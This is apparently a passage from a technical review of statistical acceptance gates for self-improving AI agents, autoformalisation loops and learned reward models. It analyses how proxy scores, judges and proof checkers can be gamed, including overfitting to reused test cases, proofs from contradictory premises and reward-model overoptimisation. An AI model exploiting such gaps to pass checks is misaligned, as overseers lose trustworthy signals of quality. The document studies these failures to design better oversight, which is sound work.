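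Machine learning competitions have the same problem, since entrants submit one model after another against the same test data. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) describe two remedies from 2015, one from *The reusable holdout* by Dwork and colleagues and the other by Blum and Hardt. Both rely on differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much any published result reveals about individual cases. Feng and colleagues note that neither remedy can evaluate a change that relies on a measurement nobody took when the test data were collected, such as a new blood marker.

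Researchers can also reuse test cases. In *GUARD*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a system that edits an agent's harness, and tried five configurations of it on the same 43 test tasks. Their main result, 80.8 per cent, is the score of the last configuration, which was the highest of the five. The average was 77.1 per cent. They disclose this, and even the weakest configuration beat the best rival method, which scored 74.5 per cent. Still, the average is probably a safer guide than the maximum to how the system would do on new tasks.

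### A margin and a cap

One fix is to require a gain too large to be luck. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes a gate that accepts a new version only if its validation score rises by at least a margin τ and it stays within a cap on capacity. Capacity measures the variety of patterns the available versions can fit.

The uniform-error bound shows why a margin works. If the sampling error is at most ε for every candidate, a rise of more than 2ε in the measured score must mean that the expected score has risen too. For 30 candidates fixed in advance and 200 test cases, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives ε = 0.13 with 95 per cent confidence. The margin would then have to be 0.27, which few updates could meet. With 10,000 cases, the margin would be about 0.04.

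The cap is necessary because a system that modifies itself does not fix its candidates in advance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin give the example of a classifier that decides by the sign of a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its utility. A polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce any labelling of 100 different points, so without a cap, a perfect score on the 100 points used for fitting would be no evidence about new ones. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that learning stays possible under every distribution of data if and only if capacity is bounded across everything the system could reach by modifying itself.

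Under both conditions, they prove that "true risk" decreases with each accepted change. True risk is the expected loss on new cases from the same source, so the theorem concerns the expected score. It also assumes that the source never changes and that the validation cases are independent of the training data.

### Counting repairs against breakages

A margin on the average does not reflect how a gain came about. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) runs the old and new versions on the same cases and counts wins, which only the new version solves, and regressions, which only the old version solves. It leaves ties out of the test. If the new version were no better, a win would be at most as likely as a regression. At equal odds, five wins and three regressions, or a better result, would occur 36 per cent of the time, and eight wins with no regressions 0.4 per cent of the time.

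The invented program from the start of the report gained three tests at its first update. If that gain came from ten repairs and seven breakages, the corresponding probability is 31 per cent. Even three repairs and no breakages would give 12.5 per cent, so a gate that required 5 per cent or less would reject the update in both cases.

SAGE can also weight a regression more heavily than a win. If a regression counts double, the test is whether wins make up more than two-thirds of the changed cases, and eight wins and no regressions give a p-value of 3.9 per cent. A further rule caps the share of previously solved cases that an update may break.

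Wang, Xia and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy gate on five benchmarks and four language models. The proposer was the same in every comparison. It edited a skill document, a set of written instructions that the model follows. SAGE reduced the regression rate, the share of solved cases that an accepted edit broke, in 19 of the 20 settings and left it unchanged in the other. Averaged over the four models, the results were as follows:

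| Benchmark | Regression rate, greedy | Regression rate, SAGE | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (advanced mathematics) | 34.8% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | 41.5% | 0% | 12.8 points |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 17.4% | 0% | 2.6 points |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8 points |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.0 points |

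Wang, Xia and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the number of regressions to prevent, and that it is small on ALFWorld and SearchQA. This is right for regressions, because the greedy gate allowed few on those two benchmarks, but the final scores fit the explanation less well. On SpreadsheetBench, SAGE removed a regression rate of 17 per cent but gained only 2.6 points, less than on either ALFWorld or SearchQA. Something else must also affect the gain, perhaps how much later proposals depend on earlier ones.

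Their test is valid for one comparison between two fixed versions. It does not limit the errors over a whole run, because the gate reuses the same validation cases in each round.

### Limiting the share of harmful acceptances

One way to cover a whole run is to limit the probability of accepting any harmful update during it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested two gates of this kind in 30 runs of 30 rounds each. One never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all the runs. The paper's own gate, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful, where "harmful" means that the expected score falls by at least a tolerance ε.

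TRUST treats each test as a series of bets. The evidence for an update starts at 1. After each case, the gate multiplies it by a factor that is larger when the new version does better. TRUST accepts the update when the evidence reaches 1/α. The gate sets the factors so that, for a harmful update, each one averages at most 1. TRUST therefore accepts a given harmful update with probability at most α, even though the gate can stop testing as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α.

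The level α changes from round to round. Suppose the limit on the expected harmful share is 0.30 and the gate spreads it equally over 30 rounds. In the first round, α is 0.01, so the evidence must reach 100. After one acceptance, α can be 0.02 and evidence of 50 is enough, because one mistake would then be half of the accepted updates instead of all of them.

If the gate has already accepted R updates, a harmful update that it now accepts can add at most 1/(R + 1) to the final harmful share. The gate accepts a harmful update with probability at most α, so the round adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share. TRUST chooses α in each round so that these amounts total no more than 0.30. A language model reads the history and assigns more of the 0.30 to candidates that look promising. If it judges them badly, the gate may miss improvements, but the guarantee still holds because TRUST fixes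 α before the test begins.

Gao and colleagues tested the gates on HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), DROP (questions about a passage, often with arithmetic) and APPS (programming), using the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The gates used 200 validation cases, and the final comparison used a separate 300. The table shows averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. PACE is an earlier gate that tests each round separately.

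| Gate | Accepted updates that did not improve the score | Largest drop during a run | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 4.96 points | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 0.01 points | 8% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 0.05 points | 14% | 24.8 points |

The statistical gates almost eliminated large drops. The greedy gate's largest drop averaged 8.48 points in its worst of the six combinations, APPS with DeepSeek. TRUST's largest drop averaged 0.27 points in its worst combination, APPS with Qwen.

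The difference in final results was much smaller. TRUST finished 1.2 points ahead of the greedy gate on average, which is about 1.3 standard errors if the runs were independent. The greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted many bad updates, but it also accepted about half of the good ones, while TRUST accepted one in seven. A developer who can test the final version thoroughly before anyone uses it may reasonably prefer the greedy gate. The drops matter more if people use each version as soon as the gate accepts it.

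The guarantee in TRUST's theorem is much weaker than the experimental results. With the settings used, the theorem allows up to 30 per cent of accepted updates, in expectation, to reduce the score by 10 points or more, and it sets no limit on how many reduce it by less. It therefore does not guarantee the 2.78 per cent found in the experiments, which counts every accepted update that failed to improve the score.

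The theorem also assumes that, on reused cases, earlier rounds inflate the measured comparison for a harmful update by at most a set amount, which was two percentage points in the main experiments. Gao and colleagues say they do not know how to find the right amount from data. The program that learned 100 answers one flip at a time would exceed any limit of this size. In a separate comparison on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, 23 per cent of accepted updates failed to improve the score when the gate made no correction for reuse, and none failed when the correction was three times the usual size.

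### How tolerated losses add up

Several of these gates allow a small loss, because a gate that required a proven gain would reject many harmless changes. Over many rounds, it matters which version the gate measures the loss against.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues explain the danger in a remark in one of their proofs. If a gate accepts any candidate that scores at most δ below the current version, T updates can lose Tδ in total. With δ = 0.02 and 30 rounds, that is 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate that measures the loss from the best score so far can lose at most δ from that score, although individual tasks can still get much worse. ESCROW's gate uses the original version, which gives a different limit again. Suppose a system starts at 0.70 and improves to 0.90, and the tolerance is 0.02:

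| The gate measures the loss from | Lowest score it can later accept |
|---|---|
| The current version | 0.88 in the next round, 0.86 in the one after, and so on down |
| The best version so far | 0.88 |
| The original version | 0.68 |

When scores are noisy, the best score so far is usually partly luck. Requiring later candidates to match it holds them to a standard that the best version itself might miss if someone tested it again.

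GUARD's own gate rejects any candidate that lowers the average score. It adds up the losses on every task whose score fell by more than 15 points, divides by the total number of tasks, and accepts the candidate only if the average rises by more than this amount. If one task in ten loses 40 points, this amount is 4 points, so the other nine must gain more than 80 points between them. In effect, the gains must exceed twice the losses. Drops of 15 points or less count as noise and are left out of the sum, though they still lower the average.

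### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug developers met this problem long before anyone built self-improving agents. To pass a non-inferiority trial, a new drug must not be worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the comparison for the next, treatment can get worse even though every trial succeeds. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng and colleagues asked whether it would also happen if a regulator let a manufacturer update diagnostic software automatically, under a rule agreed in advance.

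They assume that a manufacturer may propose any change, including one that makes the software worse. Some manufacturers have changed products to extend a patent, or to make it hard for competitors to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

Under Feng and colleagues' definition, an update is acceptable if no measure of accuracy falls by more than its margin and at least one improves. A series of acceptable updates can still lower every measure if different measures fall in different rounds. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87 per cent (the share of real blockages it finds) and a specificity of 89 per cent (the share of scans without a blockage that it correctly clears). Suppose the margin is 2 points for each measure, and one update raises sensitivity by 0.1 points and lowers specificity by 2, while the next does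 the reverse. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.9 points. After ten such pairs, sensitivity would be 68 per cent and specificity 70 per cent, even if the regulator knew both measures exactly in every round.

Feng and colleagues simulated two simple policies that test every update at a fixed significance level. The Reset policy compares each update with the version in use, so it would allow the sequence above. The Baseline policy compares each update with the version the regulator first approved, so it would stop the sequence at the second update, when both measures fall below their original values. But it would also let the software lose almost everything it had gained since that first approval. Errors accumulate under both policies. At a significance level of 5 per cent, 100 harmful proposals can lead to about five harmful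 approvals.

In the simulations, bio-creep occurred often under these simple policies. Feng and colleagues then designed two policies that control errors over the whole sequence. One, aACP-BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals. The other, aACP-BABR, limits bad approvals and bad benchmarks as ratios, so it can allow more errors when it approves more updates, as TRUST does. (A benchmark is a version that later candidates have to match.) Both policies combine three methods:

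- Alpha-investing treats the permitted error as a budget that each test spends and each approval partly restores.
- Group-sequential testing lets the regulator examine the data several times as they arrive without raising the error rate.
- Gate-keeping puts the tests in order, so that a candidate must pass one before it can take the next.

Both policies kept bio-creep under control in the simulations and approved nearly as many of the beneficial updates. They avoid the problem of reuse by testing each candidate only on data that arrive after its developer proposed it. This is practical for software used on new patients every day, as long as someone establishes the correct diagnoses. The guarantees assume that the patient population and the source of the data do not change, which Feng and colleagues describe as a simplification.

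### Accurate measurement of the wrong score

All of these statistical methods use the measured score to estimate or bound the expected score, which tells us about true quality only if the score is true quality.

Suppose the tasks in the six-task chain stand for six equally common kinds of task, and a gate tests the first update on 200 random cases. About 33 cases go from too slow to solved, and none appears to get worse. SAGE's test gives a probability of about one in nine billion that this would happen by chance. TRUST's evidence would pass 100 with moderate bets, and GUARD's gate would measure a gain of 17 points and no losses. With 10,000 cases, the update would also clear the margin of 0.04 calculated above. Every gate would accept the update, and more data would only strengthen the evidence for accepting it, although the update reduces the share of tasks the system truly solves from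 100 to 83 per cent.

In medicine, it can be hard to estimate how far a score differs from true quality. Feng and colleagues consider only software that regulators approve based on accuracy rather than patient outcomes. One of their examples is a blood test for early cancer, scored against the diagnoses doctors make within 30 months. Doctors differ in what they diagnose, and a positive test may lead them to look harder, so the test can change the diagnoses it is scored against. An approval policy could control its errors perfectly against those diagnoses and still approve updates that do nothing for patients.

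GUARD's score is further from what users want, because a language model produces it by reviewing the agent's work against a checklist, without seeing the correct answers. The theorem that the score never falls applies to this self-review on the tasks that the gate used. Zhang, Kang and colleagues therefore checked the reviewer separately against official graders. On its own, the reviewer passed 12 of 54 attempts that had failed to run properly. After they added automatic checks that ran first, no such attempt passed. On a benchmark of long-term memory, the reviewer's scores for 114 attempts correlated only weakly with the official scores, at 0.37. It was better at comparing versions, and agreed with the official order in 82 per cent of 169 pairs.

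On that memory benchmark, the gate used the reviewer's estimates without running the new versions, and it accepted all 24 candidates. On the other benchmarks it did run them, and it accepted 19 updates. The official graders scored 15 of these higher than the starting version on separate test tasks and four the same. This is better evidence about quality than the theorem provides, because the gate never used these scores. But they were compared only with the starting version's scores, so they don't show whether each update was better than the version it replaced.

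## Experiments with proof checkers and language-model judges

Mathematicians who want a computer to check an argument have to write it in a formal language, such as Lean or Isabelle/HOL. A program called a proof checker can then verify every step. In autoformalisation, a language model translates ordinary mathematical prose into the formal language. This is instructive for acceptance gates because one part of the score is close to exact. A proof checker applies fixed rules and gives the same result every time, unlike the language model used to review the agent's work in GUARD. But no such procedure exists for checking semantic fidelity, which is whether the formal text means the same thing as the original.

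### What acceptance by a proof checker establishes

If a working checker accepts a complete proof, the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises by the rules of the logic. The checker does not receive the original text, so its verdict cannot depend on whether the translation is faithful.

An example in *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. The task is to show that a cone's volume v is 65, given its base area b = 30, its height h = 6.5 and the formula v = ⅓ × b × h. A faithful Lean version declares b, h and v as positive real numbers and takes the three given equations as premises. In one of the versions that Lu and colleagues deliberately spoiled, the variables are integers. Lean then treats 1/3 as integer division, which gives 0, so the volume formula becomes v = 0 and contradicts the premise that v is positive. Anything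 follows from contradictory premises, so Lean would accept a proof that v = 65 and also a proof that v = 66.

Another spoiled version changes the base area to 31. The volume is then about 67.2, so v = 65 cannot be proved, and a gate that requires a complete proof would reject this version. A gate that only checks whether the statement is well formed would accept both. Many experiments use this weaker test because Lean allows a placeholder in place of a proof. The meaning of "accepted" therefore varies between experiments.

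### A score with four parts

Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*, built a loop that translates theorems together with their proofs. It scores each draft by

J = V × (P + C + Q) / 3.

V is 1 if Lean accepts the draft and its proof, and 0 otherwise. P measures whether the draft preserves the logic of the original theorem, C whether it has the right mathematical objects and operations, and Q whether it is clear and concise. Language-model judges estimate P, C and Q by answering nine yes-or-no questions, four for P, three for C and two for Q. An accepted draft with favourable answers to three of the P questions, all three C questions and one Q question scores (0.75 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75.

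In each round, several models write new drafts, repair drafts that Lean rejected, and revise the current draft in response to the judges' comments. The gate selects the draft with the highest estimated score and keeps it only if that score is strictly higher than the current draft's. To rank rejected drafts without having them all tie at zero, the gate replaces V = 0 with a very small number.

Zhang and colleagues assume that, with a set probability, a judge's estimate exceeds the true value by no more than some margin. Subtracting the average margin from an accepted draft's estimated score gives a lower confidence bound on its true score. They prove that at each step, either the true score does not fall or the lower bound rises, and they call this result "certified monotonicity".

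If Lean accepts both drafts, the margin is the same for both, so the lower bound rises whenever the estimate rises, which the acceptance rule already requires. The true score can still fall. Suppose the average margin is 0.30 and the estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The lower bound rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but the true score could drop from 0.90 to 0.55 without violating either bound. Any lower-bound surrogate that lies below true quality without touching it has this weakness. The theorem even allows a rejected draft to replace an accepted one, because an accepted draft that the judges give zero on everything has a lower bound of −0.30, while a rejected draft has a lower bound of 0.

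The lower bound may also fail more often than the set probability suggests, because choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts tends to select ones whose scores are too high by chance. Zhang and colleagues' claim of "provably non-decreasing quality" is therefore stronger than their proof supports.

Their second theorem, on termination, shows that the lower bound converges, because after some point it never falls and it cannot exceed 1. If a draft gets a perfect estimated score, the loop keeps that draft permanently, since no later draft can score strictly higher. The true score of that final draft is at least 1 minus the average margin, with the set probability. Without a perfect estimated score, convergence doesn't show how good the final draft is.

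Zhang and colleagues ran six rounds on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate exercises. Lean accepted 86 per cent of the miniF2F drafts after the first round and all of them after the sixth. On ProofNet, acceptance rose from 36 to 78 per cent. The table gives the average overall score J, in per cent, as computed with the gate's judge, with a second model, and with one human expert. V comes from Lean in all three cases.

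| Scored by | miniF2F, round 1 | miniF2F, round 6 | ProofNet, round 1 | ProofNet, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, the gate's judge | 57.0 | 90.3 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26.1 | 40.8 | 7.8 | 14.5 |
| One human expert | 49.5 | 66.6 | 15.7 | 41.0 |

The average rose in every round under all three, so the loop improved the translations by the expert's standards as well as the judge's. But much of the improvement comes from Lean accepting more drafts. Dividing the average by the share of drafts that Lean accepted gives the average rating of an accepted translation. On miniF2F, this rating rose by 24 points according to the gate's judge and by 9 according to the expert. On ProofNet, it rose by 15 and 9 points respectively.

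The judge and the expert disagreed most about formal quality. On ProofNet, the judge's average for Q over all drafts rose from 58 to 83 per cent, while the expert's fell from 24 to 22. Part of this may reflect different criteria, because the judge's questions concerned conciseness and consistency, while the expert also considered readability and usefulness. On miniF2F, the judge gave a perfect score to 49 per cent of the final drafts and the expert to 9 per cent, so for at least 40 per cent of the problems the loop had settled permanently on a draft that the expert considered imperfect.

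The gate seems to prevent some damage. When Goedel-Prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, repeatedly revised its own drafts using Lean's error messages but without a gate, its acceptance rate on miniF2F fell from 65 to 56 per cent over six rounds. Revising without a gate is not always harmful, however, since GPT-5.4 improved from 31 to 55 per cent under the same procedure.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the same judge in both the gate and the evaluation may leave some bias, and that a single expert provided all the human ratings, including those they used to estimate the margins. The loop also needed many model calls, averaging 53 to the generating models and 192 to the judges for each problem.

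### How a correct translation can become wrong

The averages in that experiment could hide per-case regressions. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, study how a loop of this kind can turn a correct translation into a wrong one. They call a translation correct if the proof checker accepts it and it preserves the meaning of the source. Their loop applies eight checks. Four read the proof checker's error messages. The other four use a language-model judge:

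- Grounding: does every symbol stand for something in the source or a standard library?
- Statement: does each formal statement say what its source sentence says?
- Coverage: does every claim in the source appear?
- Reasoning: does the conclusion follow from the stated premises and steps?

The reasoning check also reports some of the proof checker's errors, such as unfinished proofs. If the first draft passes all eight checks, the loop returns it unchanged. Otherwise a model revises it up to five times. A revision replaces the kept version in any of three cases:

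1. It passes all eight checks.
2. It improves the proof checker's verdict, either by gaining acceptance or by removing a class of error, whatever the judges report.
3. The proof checker's verdict stays the same, no judge finds a new fault, and at least one old fault has gone.

The checker's verdict never gets worse, because case 1 gives the best possible verdict, case 2 improves the verdict, and case 3 leaves it unchanged. If the judges always give the same answer about the same text, the kept version can change only finitely often, because the checker's verdict can improve only a limited number of times and each change under case 3 removes at least one fault.

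None of this protects meaning. The loop revises only drafts that fail a check, so a correct draft is at risk only if some check wrongly rejects it. After that, a revision that distorts the meaning can replace it by one of three routes:

- None of the judges covers the kind of change that the revision made.
- The judges that cover it report no new fault.
- The revision improves the proof checker's verdict, so case 2 accepts it even if the judges object.

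The third route is impossible for a draft that the proof checker already accepts, because the checker's verdict cannot improve. It is possible for a draft that is faithful but contains, say, a type error. A model could remove the error by changing real numbers to integers, as in the spoiled cone problem, and the revision would pass under case 2.

Xu and colleagues use the probabilities of the three routes to bound the share of problems on which a step breaks a correct translation. That share is at most the sum of the three probabilities multiplied by the share of problems with a correct version still under revision. Suppose 10 per cent of the revisions to correct versions distort the meaning and the judges miss a quarter of these. If 30 per cent of problems have a correct version under revision, a step can break correct translations through missed faults on at most 0.75 per cent of all problems.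 If 5 per cent do, the limit is 0.125 per cent. Over a whole run, the share of problems that start with a correct translation and end with a wrong one cannot exceed the share on which some check rejected a correct first draft.

### Fixes and breaks

Xu and colleagues tested the loop in Lean on ProofNet and miniF2F, and in Isabelle/HOL on e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences with written explanations, and ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and revised the translations, and GPT-5.4-mini acted as the judge inside the loop. In Lean, they prompted the model to leave out proofs, so acceptance on ProofNet and miniF2F shows only that a statement is well formed.

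They measured semantic fidelity as the share of problems whose final translation the proof checker accepts and a separate judge rates as faithful. This judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same model that wrote the translations. As a check, human annotators rated the first and last drafts of 25 problems from each dataset without seeing any judge's verdict. The table gives the percentage of problems that refinement fixed and the percentage it broke.

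| Dataset | Fixed (human, 25 problems) | Broken (human) | Fixed (model judge, all problems) | Broken (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 8 | 0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |
| miniF2F | 16 | 0 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 8 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| ProntoQA | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Refinement helped overall on the first three datasets by every measure. According to the human annotators, the share of correct translations rose from 52 to 60 per cent on ProofNet, from 60 to 76 on miniF2F and from 44 to 52 on e-SNLI. On ProntoQA, every first draft they rated was correct and remained correct after refinement.

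The human figures rest on very few cases. On e-SNLI, 16 per cent is four problems and 8 per cent is two. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, at least four of the six would be fixes 34 per cent of the time. Zero breaks in a random sample of 25 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. These samples were not random, because Xu and colleagues deliberately included more problems on which two judges disagreed. The model judge's figures cover all problems over three runs, so the near-absence of breaks on the Lean datasets is more convincing, if one trusts the judge.

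On e-SNLI, the third revision step lowered semantic fidelity from 64.0 to 63.0 per cent but did not lower the proof checker's acceptance rate. That step broke some correct translations and repaired none. With 100 problems and three runs, the drop is a loss of three correct translations out of 300, so it illustrates the theorem more than it shows how much harm to expect.

False rejections help explain why e-SNLI had the most breaks. According to the model judge, 32 per cent of its problems had a correct first draft that at least one check rejected, compared with about 4 per cent on ProofNet. About one in nine of these e-SNLI drafts ended up wrong, as did two out of six in the human sample. ProntoQA also had many false rejections (15.5 per cent) but almost no breaks, so a false rejection can lead to a break but doesn't make one likely.

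Xu and colleagues also traced individual losses of meaning to the step that caused them, this time including drafts that the proof checker had not yet accepted. They traced 13 in the first run, five on the Lean datasets and eight on e-SNLI. Three of the five Lean revisions were accepted under case 2 because they improved the checker's verdict, although the judges had flagged new faults in two of the three. The judges reported no new fault in the other two Lean revisions or in any of the eight on e-SNLI. In one of these, a step meant to repair the reasoning added a premise that someone was human, which the source did not state, and the statement judge missed it.

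Steps meant to repair types, reasoning or syntax introduced every new fault in meaning that the statement judge found in an accepted revision. About half of these faults came from steps aimed at types.

### Adding an imperfect check

A developer could respond to missed faults by adding another judge. But a new judge also rejects some correct translations, and the loop then goes on to later drafts that may be wrong. Let c be the share of problems for which the existing loop returns a correct translation that passes every check, and w the share for which it returns a wrong one that passes. Suppose the new check rejects a fraction f of the correct translations and misses a fraction m of the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the new share of wrong translations that pass lies between

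m × w and w + c × f.

The lower limit holds because the wrong translations that the new check misses still pass. The upper limit holds because the check can add a wrong pass only by rejecting a correct translation that the old loop would have returned. With c = 0.60, w = 0.20, f = 0.10 and m = 0.25, the new share of wrong passes lies between 0.05 and 0.26. A check that catches three-quarters of wrong translations could therefore leave more of them passing than before, but only if later wrong drafts replace both the wrong translations it catches and the correct ones it rejects. If the check never rejects a correct translation, it cannot raise the share of wrong passes.

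The theorem assumes that both loops go through the same sequence of drafts, but in practice a new check changes the feedback and therefore the drafts. To see whether the pattern still holds, Xu and colleagues removed one check at a time and reran the loop. The table shows the effect of removing the statement judge, in per cent. The last column is the share of passing translations that are correct.

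| Dataset and checks | Pass | Pass but wrong | Passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet, all checks | 81.0 | 9.0 | 89 |
| ProofNet, no statement judge | 88.1 | 15.2 | 83 |
| e-SNLI, all checks | 50.3 | 10.7 | 79 |
| e-SNLI, no statement judge | 84.7 | 28.0 | 67 |

The statement judge makes a pass more trustworthy, but on e-SNLI it also rejects many correct translations. There, 40 per cent of problems ended with a correct translation that passed, compared with 57 per cent without the judge. Semantic fidelity also counts translations that never passed, because the loop returns its last kept version even if it fails. Removing the judge lowered fidelity by only 2.0 points on ProofNet and 1.3 on e-SNLI, and neither change was statistically significant. The judge was thus more useful for deciding which translations to trust than for producing better ones.

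The reasoning check reduced wrong passes much more on ProofNet than on e-SNLI. Removing it from the ProofNet loop raised the share of wrong passes from 9 to 30 per cent. In that loop, 95 per cent of the faults it helped to resolve were errors reported by the proof checker, which never rejects a correct translation. On e-SNLI, where a language model decided all of the check's verdicts, removing the check raised wrong passes by 2.3 points and let another 14 per cent of all problems pass.

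Xu and colleagues wrote down 70 predictions before these and related experiments. The results went in the predicted direction for 71 per cent of them, significantly contradicted one prediction, and left the rest undecided. If confirmation also requires statistical significance, the share confirmed drops to 39 per cent, so this first test did not refute the theory but did not strongly support it.

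### How reliable the judges are

All of these bounds depend on the judges' error rates, which varied greatly between datasets. The statement judge missed 73.3 per cent of the translations that human annotators marked as faulty on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, and 9.8 per cent on miniF2F, a set of competition problems. A developer who measured the judge on competition problems and then used it on undergraduate exercises would badly overestimate the share of faulty translations it catches.

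The size of the gap is uncertain, though. The ProofNet figure rests on 13 faulty drafts and the miniF2F figure on six. Both are weighted because the samples included extra problems on which judges disagreed. Without the weights, the ProofNet judge missed six of the 13, or 46 per cent. Even if those 13 were a simple random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 19 to 75 per cent. Judges can also reject good translations. The coverage judge rejected an estimated 47.5 per cent of the e-SNLI translations that covered their source properly.

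The judge that measured semantic fidelity had similar problems. On ProofNet, it missed an estimated 72 per cent of unfaithful translations, and it approved about 83 per cent of the final translations that the proof checker accepted. If its measured error rates applied to all the final translations the checker accepted, only about 42 per cent of them would be faithful. If it missed only half of the unfaithful ones, the figure would be 69 per cent. The sample is too small to show which estimate is closer, so the fidelity scores on ProofNet are better for comparing methods than for estimating how many translations are faithful. Even that comparison assumes that the judge is equally likely to miss each method's mistakes.

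Lu and colleagues tested another judge, GPT-4, on correct statements and deliberately spoiled versions of them, with 21 spoiled versions for each correct statement. GPT-4 approved 88 to 93 per cent of the correct statements, but only 43 to 62 per cent of the statements it approved were correct. Because there were so many spoiled versions, these figures mean that it approved only about 3 to 6 per cent of them. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because one way of spoiling a statement was to add an unused variable, which leaves the theorem's meaning unchanged. But even a low rate of wrong approvals can matter when a gate is used to search through many drafts, as it did when weak programming models were resampled against imperfect tests.

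Human experts are also an imperfect reference. *ReForm* (2026) introduces 859 expert-annotated items for testing judges, and reports that human experts make semantic errors in up to 38.5 per cent of cases when they formalise mathematics. Rating a formalisation may be easier than writing one. But Zhang and colleagues used a single expert, so their evaluation cannot show how many of the disagreements with the model judge were the expert's mistakes.

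## Experiments with learned rewards and test suites

Human ratings cost too much to collect at every step of an optimisation run, so most experiments on learned rewards use two automatic scorers. The experimenters optimise only against the proxy and measure quality with a second, usually larger model. Experiments on code use two sets of tests in much the same way.

### A large reward model in place of people

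Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

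Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The score starts at 0 and its unit is one standard deviation. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy, and β reflects how quickly the gains wear off. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d² = log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, the number of candidates determines the position on the curve. With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, it looks like this:

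| Candidates | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Adding candidates cannot lower the winner's proxy score, so a gate that compared proxy scores would accept every step down this table. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

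With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Under reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, and only β shrank as the proxy grew. The amount of data also mattered, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

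A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the run sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain.

Independent normal error would have shrunk the gains without reversing them, so something else must have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If they are right, fresh labels should help. If developers divided the distance d into k equal stages and trained a new reward model for each, and α and β stayed the same, the formula predicts an extra gold score of β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

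The gold model is itself a stand-in for true quality, and an example from Gao and colleagues shows that it can misjudge answers. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is right and had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

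### The same experiment on newer models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results of methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The fit was good, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the highest gold score reached by optimising a proxy grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, varied M from 600 to 300,000, and selected from up to 8,192 candidates. The pattern held even when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

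Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. Suppose the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The expected gain is therefore no more than one could get by picking the best of about 2pM responses, which is at most

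σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 1, this limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37 per cent.

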